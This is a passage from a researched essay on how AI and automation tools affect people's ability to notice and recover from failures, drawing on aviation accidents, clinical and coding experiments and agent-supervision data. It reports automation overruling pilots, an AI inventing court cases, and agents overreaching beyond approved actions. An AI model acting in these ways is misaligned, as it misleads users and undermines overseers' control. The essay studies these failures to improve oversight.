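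Dekker and Woods (2024) call the dangerous version of this "wrong, strong and silent" automation. The automation is wrong because it acts on a model that doesn't fit the situation. It is strong because it has the authority to act, sometimes against the people in charge, and silent because it gives them little sign of what it is doing or why. Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. A program called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again after the pilots pulled it back up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

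In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), pilots and instructors described cockpit automation as powerful but sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. Woods and Sarter found that the automation was most likely to surprise crews when three conditions coincided: it acted without an immediate instruction, the crew didn't fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. An AI agent that works through a long task by itself can easily meet all three conditions.

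Each of the three words calls for a different repair. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) concentrates on silence. It argues that the interface should tell the crew what the automation is aiming for, whether it can get there, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. A pilot who knew that a single doubtful sensor was driving the nose down would have had a much better chance, though the program would still have been wrong. An interface would not have helped the woman under the taxi unless somebody watching it had the power to stop the car within the few seconds that it dragged her. Better displays help where people have time to use them. Elsewhere, designers have to make the automation wrong less often or give it less authority.

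### Automated systems that interfere with or mask one another

An organisation that buys several AI tools usually tests them one at a time. But in use, the tools share data and act on the same equipment, so one can undo another's work or hide evidence that another has failed.

Rayo and colleagues (2025), in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, studied this in eighteen aviation incidents and accidents that others had already investigated. Investigators commonly follow the crew and ask what they did wrong. Rayo's team followed the automation. For each event they traced how mismatches developed between what the people were doing, what the machines were doing and what was actually happening, and how those mismatches were or weren't resolved. Woods summarises their six findings:

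1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew's work and with each other. They may overrule the crew's attempts to fix a problem or hide another system's misbehaviour. They may also compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is even harder to recover from.
2. Automatic protections can themselves fail. If one misses a problem, it delays the diagnosis, and if it gives a false alarm, it can prompt the crew to do the wrong thing.
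3. Connections between systems can spread a failure. They can also turn what looks like a backup into a single point of failure.
4. The more complex the automation, the harder it can be to diagnose. The clues may be ambiguous, or too many alerts may bury the important one.
5. Keeping the automation in the right configuration can be a burden. Crews may not know which system has authority over what, and control can come back to them late and abruptly.
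6. Time limits what crews can do. Automation can speed a situation up, and it can misbehave in the busiest phases of a flight.

An accident that the Dutch Safety Board investigated shows how several of the problems Woods describes can combine within two minutes. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. At about 1,950 feet, the left one showed minus 8 feet.

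The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height reading from the left altimeter. That reading indicated that the aircraft was about to touch down, so the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, which would have been right for a landing. The crew had no reason to be alarmed at first because they expected low power. They had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose both speed and height.

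The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, to keep the aircraft on the descent path. As the speed fell, it raised the nose to keep the aircraft from sinking below the path, and this slowed the aircraft further. The path looked normal for a while because one system was compensating for the other's error. The instruments showed the falling speed and rising nose, but the crew were still busy with their landing checks.

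At about 460 feet the crew received a warning that the aircraft was about to stall, meaning its wings would stop producing enough lift. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, and during the handover the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Several seconds passed before the crew applied full power. By then the aircraft was too low to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

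The altimeter fault might have been only a nuisance if either automatic system had been absent. The engines would not have gone to idle by themselves without the autothrottle, and a pilot flying by hand would have had to keep pulling the nose up and might have felt that something was wrong. The safety board also criticised the rushed approach, so the automation does not fully explain the accident.

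In most of the findings, Rayo's team claims only that such things can happen, and eighteen cases are enough to establish that. The cases cannot show how often they happen, because the team chose only events in which something had gone wrong. The study's title mentions both help and hindrance, but all six findings concern hindrance.

Most of the systems in these aircraft also followed fixed rules, and Woods is extending the lesson to AI agents by analogy. The analogy is hard to dismiss because the trouble on Flight 1951 came from two systems acting on the same aircraft with different information, not from the rules. A company can recreate that problem with any two agents. If one agent had been restarting Bluesky's servers during the outage while another closed alerts as soon as a server came back, the engineers would have seen a series of solved problems.

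### Which of these failures do human colleagues also produce?

Omission is the clearest example of a failure that predates AI. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan, though many had looked straight at it. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when they were assessing whether the patient had melanoma. Omissions by AI may even be easier to fix. When Shin passed GPT-4o mini's reports to a second model and asked it to look for critical omissions, the second model recovered all 24 missing findings. It raised three false alerts on 24 matching cases with nothing to find. Nobody has shown that this works on real scans, but a second reading by a radiologist would be difficult to arrange as cheaply.

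People also interfere with and cover for each other. Two pilots can push their controls in opposite directions, and a nurse who quietly corrects a colleague's prescriptions hides the colleague's problem from the ward. But two people in the same room can ask each other what they are doing, while the autopilot and autothrottle on Flight 1951 had no way to compare their height readings and detect the mismatch.

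People also often act on a false picture of the situation. In what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident, the crew and the automation together turn a minor event into a disaster through a series of small misunderstandings, and the crew's picture is often as wrong as the machine's. But people differ from machines in how readily they doubt that picture. A driver who had just felt an impact and could no longer see the pedestrian would probably have got out to look. Some drivers would not have, but the taxi's software had no way to register that the situation didn't make sense.

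People also make common-source errors when they rely on a bad textbook or a mistaken guideline. These errors usually spread more slowly, and the people who apply a guideline vary, so someone may depart from it and discover that it was wrong. Copies of one AI model vary much less. The difference is one of degree, but it matters a great deal to an organisation that relies on colleagues to catch each other's mistakes.

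Of the failures that AI tools produce, fluent error least resembles the mistakes people make. People sometimes bluff or are confidently wrong, but hardly any lawyers would invent six court decisions and then write out their text when the judge asked for them, because that would be fraud and could end their careers. Partners who review a junior lawyer's brief have learned to look for weak arguments and missed cases, because juniors make those mistakes. Before 2023, they had little reason to check whether the cited cases existed.

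## How AI tools change people's ability to notice failures

The invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* looked just like real ones, so even an alert, diligent and competent lawyer could have missed the failure when reading them.

### What noticing depends on

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them and how well the available interventions work. They also say that organisations must provide time, among other things. During a shift, a worker's ability to notice failures depends on cues, expectations, time and an independent view of the situation.

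*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical nurse working nights on an understaffed surgical ward, where alarms have been going off for hours, mostly for nothing. An AI dashboard labels one patient "low risk", so she moves on to the others. Minutes later, the patient's oxygen falls dangerously low. The algorithm had failed to detect a slow rise in his heart rate over several hours.

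The heart rate was a visible cue, but the label was quicker to read. AI agents can make cues even harder to find because much of their work happens out of view. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their coding agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that you can't really see what an agent's sub-agents are doing. Showing everything doesn't solve this, since 42% of those surveyed sometimes skipped or stopped reading the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read.

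The label also gave the nurse an expectation. She would have read a "low risk" patient's chart differently from the chart of a patient she knew nothing about, and months of correct labels would have strengthened that expectation.

A dashboard that sorts alarms should give a nurse more time, unless the hospital responds by giving her more patients. But checking the tool also takes time. One developer interviewed complained that an agent can't make work faster if it needs a click every ten seconds. Another said that when he has three hours to deliver something, he reads none of the code, tests whether it works and ships it.

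An independent view is a way of learning about the situation without relying on the tool. For example, the nurse could have gone to look at the patient or asked a colleague who had not seen the label.

A tool can also improve these conditions. A dashboard that highlighted the heart-rate trend would have made the cue stronger. Researchers have to measure the effect for each tool, which requires separating several reasons a person might miss a failure.

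### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a nurse who would have recognised an emergency from the chart might rate the patient as stable because the dashboard does.

When a nurse doesn't open a patient's chart, complacency, overload and reasonable trust in the automation can look the same to an observer. A complacent nurse monitors less because the automation has usually worked, so she doesn't open the chart. An overloaded nurse would open it if she had time. A nurse with reasonable trust has decided that opening it isn't worth the time, and she may be right.

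Suppose a developer's tool makes a serious error in one task out of fifty, and a ten-minute check would find half of those errors. If an error takes five hours to repair, the check saves only three minutes per task on average, so skipping it is sensible. If an error could take a hundred hours to repair, the check saves an hour on average, and skipping it is reckless. In both cases, an investigator would later find that the developer had accepted faulty work without checking it.

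Psychologists have studied complacency and automation bias for decades, mostly with older automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review treated the two problems as distinct but explained both by how people allocate their attention. If that is right, they will often occur together, and overload will make both worse.

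Researchers can identify automation bias only if they know what a person would have decided without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments with AI support. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the AI was wrong, because this error can only happen in those assessments.

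The experts made some of their assessments under time pressure, which partly separates the effects of bias from those of overload. They gave up correct judgements about equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. More time would therefore not have removed the problem, though it might have made the errors smaller. The comparison is only descriptive, because too few cases remained for the statistical tests the researchers had planned.

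### The nursing experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods later tested something close to their hypothetical ward and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and could see the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results in every one. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes this as a remote monitoring scenario.

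For some cases they had no AI help. For the others, the help took one of three forms:

- **A prediction**, which was a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.
- **Annotations**, which marked the data relevant to the patient's condition.
- **Both together**.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

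Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well participants told emergencies apart from patients who were in no danger. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies four points higher on average. A 100% loss would reduce that difference to zero, and a 120% loss would mean they rated emergencies almost a point lower than the other patients.

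The losses were largest where one might have expected people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves, so in principle each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. But participants got those easy cases wrong as well when they saw a misleading prediction.

Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly help people catch its mistakes, even when the marked data did not support it. Annotations alone had weaker effects in the same directions as the predictions. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". People might have paid more attention to the data if the prediction had been displayed less prominently. But the result agrees with an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026). In that study, systematically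 biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

This was automation bias in the strict sense, since the researchers could compare judgements made with and without the tool, and ten cases are too few for much complacency to build up. The researchers report follow-on analyses suggesting that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They conclude that the AI had changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants had neither stopped trying nor deliberately handed over the decision. What participants thought is harder to establish than the ratings they gave, but if the conclusion is correct, telling staff to be more careful will achieve little.

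The experiment is an example of *joint activity testing*, which the Ohio State group has been developing since 2020. Testers have people and an AI tool work together on cases of varying difficulty, chosen so that the tool does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. They then report the results for each set of cases separately. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed the effect on the easy cases. The method is slow and expensive, and most of the group's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. This one could be much larger because the nursing students took part through a course.

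Morey, Rayo and Woods report that every joint activity test they have run has revealed significant weaknesses in tools that had looked impressive in isolation. They are recommending their own method, and testers who look for hard cases will usually find some. The weaknesses are still real, but the tests alone cannot show how often staff would run into them.

### The point at which the average benefit disappears

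Whether such a tool helps on average depends on how often it misleads. Suppose for simplicity that every prediction is either accurate or misleading, and call the misleading share *w*. The average change in performance is then

(1 − w) × gain − w × loss

which is zero when

w = gain / (gain + loss).

With the smallest gain and largest loss from the nursing experiment, w is 53 / (53 + 120), or about 31%. With the largest gain and smallest loss, it is 67 / (67 + 96), or about 41%. The midpoints, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, give 36%. A tool could therefore mislead nurses on one patient in three and still slightly improve their average performance.

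The midpoints give these results at lower rates:

| Share of misleading predictions | Average change in performance | Patients per 1,000 with a misleading prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +58% | 10 |
| 5% | +52% | 50 |
| 20% | +26% | 200 |
| 36% | about 0 | 360 |

A hospital that looked only at the average improvement of 52% would miss that, for 50 in every 1,000 patients, its nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a stable patient. Some of those patients would be easy cases that the same nurses would have recognised without the tool.

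The average also weights all changes in a rating equally, even though failing to worry about a collapsing patient may be fatal and worrying a little less about a stable one just saves some attention. If a unit of loss matters *k* times as much as a unit of gain, the break-even share becomes gain / (gain + *k* × loss). It falls from 36% to about 5% when *k* is 10, and to about 0.6% when *k* is 100. *k* can't be estimated from the experiment, so each hospital has to choose it.

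These figures are rough because the published gains and losses come from the most correct and most misleading predictions, and a real tool would produce many in between. The formula also assumes that a misleading prediction does the same damage however rare it is. But people may trust a tool more as its errors become rarer, and each remaining error would then do more harm than the table implies.

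But a sufficiently accurate tool may do little harm of this kind. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without an AI model. The model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists lost accuracy after using the AI in 32 observations, and 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That would be one in ten of the wrong predictions, far fewer than the nursing experiment would suggest. The pathologists were working in their own specialty, and the model's developers also reported the trial. But they counted the losses separately from the gains, so a hospital can judge whether the losses are acceptable.

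### Checking an agent's work

People can accept a prediction in a second, but they are supposed to inspect an agent's work before accepting it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Many checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had been doing well, and some did so on purpose. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

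The researchers then asked 36 people who knew basic Python to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, so the code broke one requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

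Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code or questioning the agent. The researchers traced where these efforts failed. In one task, the agent had to write a program that totalled a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To reveal the error, a test had to include a refund, such as one charge with an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

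Participants tested a risk relevant to the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 of them they produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. Participants failed most often when deciding what to test. Asking the agent to check its own code does not give the user independent verification unless the user knows what the agent tested and what it left out.

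Time on task was a much better indicator than confidence of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who measured oversight by activity would have rated them poorly.

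People with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People needed knowledge of the work itself to notice the defects, and that knowledge may fade if they stop doing the work.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at most. The evidence from the experiment's two rounds is firmer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks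 went to the right place and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

The experiment has no condition in which participants reviewed human-written code, so it cannot show that the agent made them worse at finding defects. Participants caught 8% of defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so the overall rate depends on which defects were used. The study does show that people can check work, feel sure and still miss a problem, so neither a record of review nor the reviewer's confidence is good evidence that the work is sound.

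### What experienced users do differently

Experiments last an hour or two, but people use coding agents for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

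Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their strategy from approving every action to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong, as a sensible supervisor of people might. It also found that between August and December 2025, its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On this reading, approving every action was never very useful, and users are right to spend their attention elsewhere.

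The rise in interruptions does not necessarily mean that users are more vigilant. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but under automatic approval the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users were paying less attention. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came from users who had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the pattern may not carry over to other work because software is unusually easy to test.

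Practitioners report both changing how they supervise agents and becoming less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and half said they set limits in advance. But 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". People probably under-report this kind of lapse, and the respondents were volunteers, so the true share could be higher or lower.

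Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are missing problems, because a careful user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. They also describe a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions in which the agent overreached went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

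The same dispute arises over code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 28% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42% in their latest tenth, while the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. The AI submissions had not become smaller either.

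The researchers think habituation fits these results best. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code but still inspect it as closely, whereas the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments most. However, better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because even a reviewer who reads every line has little to say about good code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that the agents received updates during the period. Reviewers also took longer to respond, a median of 13.5 hours compared with 3.9 earlier on, which the researchers attribute mainly to growing queues.

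Some indirect evidence supports the better-strategy reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people with more expertise in the task let Claude do more per instruction, about twelve actions for experts compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. So people can delegate a lot and still recover well. But Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by what the user asked it to verify and whether the user tended to correct it. The finding is therefore close to circular, since people who checked well were more likely to be rated as experts. It also concerns knowledge of the task, not long experience with the tool.

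Only a count of the errors that got past experienced and inexperienced users could show whether the new strategy works, and none of these studies made one. The strategy would be working if errors stayed level or fell while approvals rose. Until someone measures this, the safest conclusion is that experienced users have largely stopped treating approval as a check. An organisation that still relies on the approval step as its safeguard has what Gaube and colleagues would call an illusion of control, even if its staff watch their agents closely in other ways.

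### What laboratory tasks leave out

The participants in the nursing and coding experiments worked alone on cases that strangers had chosen. A nurse on a real ward can check on the patient, ask the colleague who cared for him yesterday or call a doctor. She has also had time to learn the tool's weaknesses, and teams that have used it for a year may have warned each other that it misses slow deterioration. A single session is too short to develop such knowledge. Only 12 of the 462 participants in the nursing experiment were licensed nurses, so its results are weak evidence about experienced staff and even weaker evidence about experienced teams.

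Practised teams might therefore notice more failures than these experiments suggest, but they might also notice fewer. In the coding experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three, and after the first round the participants knew that work could pass the checks and still be wrong. At work, an agent may produce months of good code before a serious defect, so reviewers would have much stronger expectations of success. They may also have other tasks to finish and no researcher watching. On the other hand, mistakes have consequences at work, which might make reviewers more careful than the participants, some of whom admitted that they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

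Morey, Rayo and Woods cite research suggesting that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake. This finding concerns individuals. Whether a team does better depends on whether its members still look at different evidence, which an experiment with one person and one screen cannot test.

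## How AI tools change people's ability to recover from failures

After noticing that an AI tool is wrong, a worker may still have to stop it, undo what it did and finish the job herself, and she can fail at any of these steps. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who recognised a silent defect could repair it, but the programs were short and no users were waiting for a service to be restored.

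To take over from a tool, a person has to know how to do the work, know what state the work is in and have enough time left. Using the tool may cause her skill to fade or keep her from acquiring it, and the tool may hand the work back late or without the information she needs.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* concerns industrial plants whose operators had gone from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it. Her argument about skill runs roughly as follows:

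1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly the routine part.
2. People maintain their skill by doing routine work.
3. People are left with what the designers could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. These cases are rare and often hard.
4. A rare, hard case takes more skill than a routine one.

Operators therefore need more skill than before but get less practice. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

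The second premise is true only of some work, because routine work maintains only the skills it uses. A programmer who writes ordinary code every day also practises reading code and tracing errors, which she will need during an outage. A pharmacist who counts tablets is not practising how to spot a dangerous combination of drugs, so she loses no skill she needs in an emergency if a machine does the counting. The conclusion also depends on nobody replacing the lost practice, but an employer could set aside time for work without the tool.

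Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand. The plants depended on those skills, which later operators would not have. If she was right, short studies should find little harm among experts and more among people who are still learning.

### Skills that decay

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

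Four Polish centres installed the AI tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

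The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers name. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies almost doubled, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways other than age and sex. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. Zhou (2025), a specialist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients in the second period were examined without AI.

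A secondary result of the study was that doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the 28.4% they had found before the tool was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined in this way. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection would also have fallen both with and without the tool.

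Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did almost half of the diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognize an adenoma. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on a tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right, because poor concentration and lost skill need different remedies.

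Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial with a better design, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

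| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' polyp detection barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the tool was on. They seem to have kept part of that gain afterward, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the average came mostly from the other four. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared, and they found neither learning nor loss of skill.

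This result weakens the case for decay but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, to a rise of about two. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could not have detected a doctor beginning to miss only very small adenomas. Still, other work points away from decay. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A hospital should therefore treat the loss as possible but not established.

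Three months is also a short time to look for skill decay. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen et al., 2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on their software's automated functions for years. The staff remained accountable for work they no longer understood well enough to do themselves. The paper explains this as a loop. As people rely more on the software, they and their managers grow complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, do less to maintain their own competence and check the results less carefully. Their skill erodes, which makes them rely on the software even more. The workers and managers may not notice, because the software keeps producing the accounts.

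The accounting firm is closer than the colonoscopy studies to what Bainbridge described, because the staff had stopped doing the work and lost their skills slowly. But it is weaker evidence that the software caused the loss. The study covered one firm and had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the staff would have known without the software, or how many other firms avoid the loop. The software was also not a modern AI tool. The case does show that skill erosion can go unnoticed for years, so a manager's not seeing a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

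### Skills never learned

People who are new to a task have no skill to lose, but a tool may do the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

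The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had more to debug. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and many more of the errors in the group without AI concerned how Trio works. This agrees with Cook's point that people learn the limits of safe operation by encountering failure.

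Much seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24% and were the slowest. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated to learn from the start.

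The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so it measured early learning rather than the skill a professional would have after a year. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to let the assistant do the work. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for seven years or more, so the result applies at least as much to experienced people learning a new tool as to beginners learning to code. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave people even less to do, but they did not test this.

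No one appears to have repeated the experiment exactly, but a related one had a similar result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students three programming tasks in C and analysed the results of 55 of them. Students using ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and those using ordinary web search scored 69%. Both groups then answered questions about their work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group got 41% right and the web search group got 53%. Two days later, the figures were 39% and 52%. The gap appeared immediately and hardly changed, so the ChatGPT group had probably learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

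Some of the questions were about details of the code the students had just submitted. The ChatGPT group considered only 45% of that code their own, compared with 81% in the other group, and people remember less about code they did not write. The lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the students had become worse programmers. Bergh and Vassar also describe an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help did not significantly affect what they retained, immediately or a week later.

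Some tools may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with an AI detection tool did better colonoscopies afterwards than doctors who trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference. But the result is plausible, because the tool marks growths that the trainee might have missed and leaves her to identify and remove them, so each mark can serve as a lesson. A coding assistant that writes the whole program leaves the learner with nothing to do except accept it. There is reason for caution even about detection tools, since the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did not keep their gains.

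Nobody knows how much learning is being lost in actual workplaces. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of how people use AI cover huge numbers of workers but mostly show them applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure whether people learn something new, but only on a small scale. A company could therefore see its output rise for years before discovering that its newer staff cannot work without the tool.

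### Handovers that come late or without context

Besides skill, the person taking over needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who control a process by hand develop this understanding as they work. Someone who has only been watching for alarms knows much less about the state of the process when one goes off, and may have to act before there is time to learn more.

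An AI agent can make a failure harder to understand because it changes the system before a person takes over. Suppose an agent has spent twenty minutes on an outage. It has restarted some servers, undone a recent release and raised a memory limit, and now it hands the problem to an engineer. She has to work out which symptoms come from the original fault and which come from the agent's attempts to fix it. The agent's log lists every action, but she has to read it while the service is down, and she may not be able to tell from it which explanations the agent has already ruled out.

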